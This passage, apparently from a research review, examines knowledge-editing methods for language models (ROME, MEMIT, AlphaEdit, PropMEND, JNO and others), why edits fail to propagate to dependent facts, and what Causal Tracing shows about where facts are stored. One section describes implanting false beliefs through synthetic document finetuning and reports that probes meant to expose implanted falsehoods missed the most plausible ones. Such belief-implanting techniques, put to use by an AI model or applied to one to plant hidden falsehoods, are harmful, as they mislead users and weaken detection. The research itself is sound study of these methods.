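If the deeper layers hold an unedited copy of the fact, editing them as well should help. Zhang and colleagues' editor, IFMET, makes an ordinary edit in the shallow layers, then a second edit in deeper layers using a two-hop prompt that ends in the new fact. On 3,000 MQuAKE questions with step-by-step prompting, it scored 31.01%, against 17.04% for PMET and 18.1% for ROME. They built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so some may have been close to the test questions. But that can't explain the whole gain, because in a smaller test,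 using the two-hop prompts on the shallow layers scored only 15.07%, slightly less than PMET's 15.94%. Editing the deeper layers with the ordinary prompt scored 17.69%, and the full method scored 28.38%.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) accept that deeper layers matter but think that layers are too coarse a description. They distinguish two kinds of neuron in the MLP layers. Value neurons directly raise the probability of the answer. Query neurons carry the hidden subject and activate value neurons, usually one or two layers later. When they switched off the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 or layer 18 of GPT-J, its performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% and 61.9% respectively. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19.

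Yang and colleagues therefore argue that an editor should change both query and value neurons, without assuming that they are always in the same place. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the relevant layers are close together and shift with the type of fact. Their editor, also called ACE, averaged 46.45% on GPT-J, against 37.01% for PMET, and 58.24% on Qwen3-8B, against 20.78%. But for questions with a single edited fact on GPT-J, MEMIT scored 64.30% and ACE 45.26%. The main comparison also leaves out IFMET, the most relevant rival, so it is unclear how much editing the query neurons helps. And the paper places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although its own ranking of that model's layers stops at 27. The general pattern of one set of neurons activating another is better supported than the neurons' exact locations.

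### Facts with similar gradients change together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that would predict which related facts an edit reaches. They used the gradient of a fact, which records how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of its answer. If two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, a change to one should affect the other. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

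GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here x is the fact to be edited, y is a related fact, and q and a are the question and answer for each. A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal.

They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared this similarity with success on RippleEdits questions. They measured success by the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct and by the increase in the correct answer's log-probability. The correlation reached at most 0.85, and it disappeared on questions about facts that the edit should leave unchanged.

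However, gradient similarity predicts only that an edit will spread, and the result can be wrong. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The plain and negated sentences had very similar gradients, so the edit changed both in the same direction. The paper's abstract links its failure cases to low similarity, but this failure occurred with high similarity. The models also answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

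Qin and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link between gradient similarity and propagation. Two questions that share a subject and most of their wording may have similar gradients and also be easy to answer together, without one causing the other. Their data also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within each one. To show causation, someone would have to change the gradient similarity between two facts, hold everything else fixed, and see whether propagation changed.

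Hidden states predict an edit's side effects better than gradients do. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of two facts at the subject's last token. Across five editors and three models, the rank correlation with the size of the side effects was between 0.70 and 0.92, against 0.31 to 0.69 for gradients. They chose their test pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations, and they measured how much an answer's probability moved, not whether it moved in the right direction. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found side effects far from the edit, with right answers turning wrong up to five links away from an updated fact.

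### Training an editor to propagate

If ROME's objective does not reward propagation, one remedy is to use an objective that does. PropMEND, from Liu and colleagues, does this by changing how MEND is trained. Like MEND, it uses auxiliary networks to turn the gradient for a new sentence into a weight update. During training, it applies this update, asks the edited model questions, and adjusts the auxiliary networks to improve the answers.

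PropMEND trains on propagation questions, which ask about consequences of the edited fact, whereas MEND used paraphrases of the fact itself. The loss is the average of −log p(aᵢ | qᵢ) over the propagation questions, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated questions. After training, nobody has to write propagation questions for a new fact.

Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, which they built from well-known entities and relations to rule out missing background knowledge. Each item tells a short story about an invented person or company. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States and spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born.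 The table gives the percentage of propagation questions answered correctly.

| Method | RippleEdits, answer not in the edit | Controlled, familiar entities and relations | Controlled, both unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 9.2 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Fact placed before the question | 22.4 | 63.1 | 51.9 |
| Full continued training | 7.8 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 12.7 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 22.4 | 64.0 | 17.7 |

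On familiar items, meaning those whose entities and relations also occurred in the editor's training data, PropMEND did as well as putting the fact in the prompt. No other weight editor in the comparison came close. PropMEND's performance depended on its training questions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases in a smaller version of PropMEND, the score fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

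In the last column, where both the entities and the relations are unfamiliar, PropMEND fell to 17.7%, while the prompt still gave 51.9%. PropMEND scored 34.7% when only the entities were unfamiliar and 33.3% when only the relations were. With 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000 and auxiliary networks about 20 times as large, it reached 98.5% on familiar items but still only 17.8% on unfamiliar ones. The larger networks have 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model they edit, and the dataset has only 189 real entities and 38 relations, so the networks may have learned only how to propagate facts about those. PropMEND shows that a weight update can spread to a fact's consequences, but not that an editor can learn to do this for facts in general.

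### Editing the neighbouring facts as well

Another approach is to decide in advance which facts should change and which should stay. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, handles the second half. It passes each weight change Δ through a projection matrix P, which removes whatever would alter the layer's output for a set of protected keys K₀:

Δ = ΔP, so that ΔK₀ = 0

Park and colleagues describe the protected keys as coming from existing knowledge unrelated to the edit. Protecting these keys helps preserve unrelated facts, but a constraint on keys can't separate two facts that share a key, such as the Eiffel Tower's city and its architect.

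In June 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether edits to GPT-J updated dependent facts and left others unchanged. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer for 60.47% of the facts that should have changed, but it lost the right answer for 65.92% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit updated more of the dependent facts (66.83%) but also disturbed more of those that should have stayed the same (71.19%).

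The 60.47% figure isn't comparable to ROME's scores from 2023, which were as low as 5.5% for logical generalization, because the same editor was tested on different questions. According to their appendix, Huang and colleagues took only the edits from RippleEdits. They generated their own dependent facts with logical rules, chose their own preserved facts, and averaged over these new sets.

They also grouped the edits by key similarity. Edits damaged preserved facts more when the keys of those facts were closer to the edited key, as the simplified formula suggests. Edits tended to propagate more to dependent facts when the keys were moderately similar, but could propagate less when the keys were very similar and the two facts needed different answers. One matrix can't easily map two almost identical keys to very different values.

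Their editor, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans for this before it changes any weight. It lists the facts that should change and searches for all their new values vᵢ together, by minimising

Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each new answer oᵢ* likely. The second keeps changes small, especially for a key close to a preserved one (a high dᵢ). The third penalizes very different values for two facts with similar keys (a high sᵢⱼ). The constants α and β set the balance. If the planned values don't produce the intended answers, JNO rejects the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values with AlphaEdit's constraint.

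On an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, while the best scores from other editors were 63.1% and 58.7%. Every editor received the neighbouring facts as additional edits. The scores therefore measure how well each method writes a prepared list of consequences into a model, an easier task than propagating one fact. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no finite list guarantees the right answer for facts outside it.

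### Synthetic documents and belief depth

Synthetic document finetuning replaces surgical edits with training on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with AlphaEdit and with prompting. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in most editing studies. The facts ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

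They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and the change should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
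- Internal representation is whether the model's states for the false statement resemble its states for true ones. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true from false statements.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting spread the fact to indirect tasks about as well as document training did, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Only document training did well on all three measures for most facts. In a stricter test with an 8-billion-parameter model, probes designed to expose implanted falsehoods still missed the most plausible ones.

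Blatantly false claims were harder to implant. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's internal states also differed between such claims and real knowledge.

The comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaEdit, because each of its edits takes a single subject and replaces one object. Slocum and colleagues described each false fact in several paragraphs, which they had to break into separate one-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. Some claims didn't fit the format, such as one about the narrow margin of a 2022 vote in Kansas. The model couldn't connect the pieces if they cut the context, but if they kept it, the key no longer represented just the subject. More rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The result is better evidence of AlphaEdit's limits on complex stories than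 of how far a single edited triplet spreads.

Document training also used far more data, with 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The descriptions these documents were based on included possible implications of the fact, so the model may have read some of the consequences instead of inferring them. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect ones.

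The size of the weight change seems to matter less than what the model trains on. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with rank-one updates, which have the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. These did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted the facts strongly after ten. Such training normally updates many matrices across the network, so the result doesn't show that editing a single layer would work.

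Document training has a specificity problem of its own. The trained models sometimes mentioned the new fact when answering only distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each document with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

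## What the failures show about where facts are stored

Cohen and colleagues described the changes that editors make as "mostly applied at a surface-level". They didn't claim that this refutes the idea of localized facts, and they left the mechanism behind ripple effects to later work. It is still tempting to read the poor scores as proof that ROME edits the wrong place. Whether they are depends on which of three claims is in question:

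- **Recall:** the states that middle MLP layers produce at the subject's last token carry information that the model needs to recall the fact.
- **Choice of layer:** Causal Tracing shows which layer to edit.
- **Replacement:** a successful edit at that layer replaces the model's knowledge of the fact.

The claim about recall could be true even if the other two are false.

### The evidence about recall

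Causal Tracing tests the recall claim directly, and later work mostly supports the original finding. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the tracing on models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token stood out again. Two other methods gave nearly the same ranking of layers, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. One of them sets the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers to zero in an otherwise normal run, so it supports the finding without relying on the repair of a corrupted prompt.

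The exact layer is much less certain. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, though this comes from only a handful of prompts. The layer also appears to vary with the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the same kind of rule peaked in layers 13 to 15. Tracing therefore gives better evidence for a broad region at a particular token than for one exact layer.

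### Tracing and the choice of layer

The ROME paper found a match between tracing effects and editing success, but only on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this also holds for individual facts. (Peter Hase later led the work on model editing as belief revision.)

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, tracing peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and computed a rewrite score:

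rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false object. A score of 1 means the edit made this object certain, and 0 means the edit left its probability unchanged. For the tracing effect, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and measured the share of the lost probability that came back. If tracing is a good guide, a fact with a strong effect at some layer should be easier to edit there.

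At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with strong tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation between facts for tracing to predict. Paraphrase scores are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance. Adding tracing raised that to 30.3%, a larger gain than before but still a very small one.

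Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts. The results were also similar with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with effects measured only at the subject's last token.

They then considered whether inserting a false fact is too different from what tracing measures. They designed four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing, and tried them with several editors. The table shows how much tracing added to the choice of layer in explaining variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points.

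| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Finetuning five layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection | Make a false answer more probable | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer given when the subject was noised | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less probable | <0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more probable | <0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer more probable while the subject is noised | 0.3 | 3.2 |

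Fact Forcing is a partial exception. It is the task most like tracing, since both start from a noised subject and try to recover the true answer. But tracing explained only 3.2 extra points at best, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results. The task also has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model's states carry information about a fact during a run, but not necessarily where a change to the weights can best alter the output. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same running state, so a strong change in one layer may override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note, against this hypothesis, that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where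 information enters.

Tracing did help with editing by identifying the subject's last token as a good place to edit, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the same token worked best in diffusion models. The rank correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. The researchers chose the final layers by trying them out.

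*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for tracing in Gemma 3, a model that handles both images and text. Editing the layers chosen by tracing gave a score of 75.0% on a fine-grained test of generalisation, against 70.9% for the last three layers, but a lower score on the matching test of specificity (17.4% against 19.8%). Because the last three layers are a weak baseline, the comparison shows that tracing can beat a poor default, but not that it finds the best layer.

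### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often use editing to confirm where in a model a behaviour is located. If changing a component changes the behaviour, they conclude that the component is responsible for it. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how this inference can go wrong in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

They started from an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The method uses linear probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. With the original shifts, shifting these heads clearly worked better than shifting random ones, which looks like good evidence that they control truthfulness.

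Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained small updates, restricted to the heads being tested, to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones. They scored the results on a measure that combined how truthful and how informative the model's answers were. Editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 chosen by probing, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, 5 matched the result of training across all the heads, and none of those 5 had high probing accuracy.

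The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may still have a special role in how the model ranks given answers. The experiment also tested truthfulness, a general tendency, in attention heads, so it doesn't show that random MLP layers would work equally well for changing a fact about the Space Needle.

A successful edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere do worse. The ROME paper made such a comparison, but Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved high rewrite scores at almost every layer they tested. Getting the model to output the new object is therefore very weak evidence about where the old fact was stored.

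### From failed propagation to failed localization

The argument against localization is based on the assumption that a model keeps a fact in one place and uses that place whenever the fact is relevant. If so, rewriting the place where the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location should change every answer that depends on the location. Many of these answers don't change correctly after a ROME edit, which would mean that ROME edits the wrong place.

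Either assumption could be false. If GPT-J keeps a second copy of a fact in deeper layers, as Zhang and colleagues argue, each copy could still be local, and ROME would be editing the right one for direct questions.

The model may also store a consequence as a separate fact. Zhang and colleagues mention that a model may answer a two-hop question through one combined relation, without passing through the intermediate step. A model that has often read that the Eiffel Tower is in France does not need to infer this from the tower being in Paris. Changing the city could then leave the country unchanged, even if the editor had accurately found where the model stores the city.

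MEND and ordinary finetuning don't rely on localization, and they also propagate edits poorly, so editing the wrong location can't be the general explanation. A more likely shared cause is that all of these methods optimize for the new statement and not for its consequences. ROME's location could still be wrong, because different methods can fail for different reasons.

The success of in-context editing shows that a model can often draw the inference when the prompt states the new fact, so a general inability to reason is unlikely to explain ROME's failures. But it gives no evidence about which weights held the old fact, because in-context editing changes no weights. The two methods also differ in where they act. Attention can bring information from the prompt into the computation at many layers, including those that handle the second step of a two-hop question, whereas a ROME edit acts mainly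 where the subject's key appears.

Failed propagation is much better evidence against the replacement claim. If a model gives the new answer to a direct question but the old answer to a question that depends on the edited fact, the edit hasn't replaced everything the model had learned about that fact. Old answers are stronger evidence than abstentions or unrelated text, which could also come from damage caused by the edit.

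### Can better localization help?

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept that Causal Tracing is a poor guide but argue, in direct reply to Hase and colleagues, that other ways of locating facts are more useful. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. They argue that methods that measure only effects on the output tend to pick the extraction components. Editing those components can change one form of the answer while the old fact remains available in the model's internal states.

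They tested this on two Gemma models and Llama 3, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from the model's states and picked the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then finetuned only those layers and compared the result with baselines that included finetuning components chosen by Causal Tracing.

Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits guided by other localization methods, with a lead of more than 40% on athletes. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes. This brought back as much as 63% of the old knowledge about the other half after tracing-guided edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still read the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers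 of the tracing-guided models, so those edits had changed the output without replacing the knowledge behind it.

This is good evidence that some localization methods are better than others. When the task was to change the sport of every athlete in a category, the advantage was smaller and most methods did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup layers again gave the best multiple-choice results, but the retraining test showed no clear difference between the methods. Multiple-choice questions test the edited fact in a new format, so these results don't show that better localization would fix ripple effects.

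For those, the more relevant evidence comes from two editors based on more detailed accounts of recall, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other by Yang and colleagues. Both did better on multi-hop questions, but Zhang and colleagues' editor also needed two-hop prompts, so finding the additional location was only part of the solution.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by planting information in known weights before trying to remove it, a task called unlearning. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

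They then measured how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the existing methods tested, including AlphaEdit, scored above 0.515. A simple method given the correct weights scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest addresses after further training designed to bring them back, though one existing method resisted that training equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers.

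That is evidence that knowing the true location is useful, but it doesn't test Causal Tracing. Boglioni and colleagues didn't run tracing on their models and took AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work. Scattering a fact over random individual weights is also an artificial way to store it, and an editor restricted to a few MLP matrices could never target all of those weights.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. Their localization score identified the planted storage sites almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale, but the storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Training small added matrices (LoRA) instead gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

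The two findings are compatible. *LACUNA* shows that a simple method can work well when it has the right location, but not that every other location would work worse. Qian and colleagues compared locations directly and found that the storage site usually had no advantage. Separately, they selected the most promising weights for removing the same information under two different unlearning objectives. Only about 14% of all the selected weights appeared in both sets, so the best place to intervene depends heavily on the objective.
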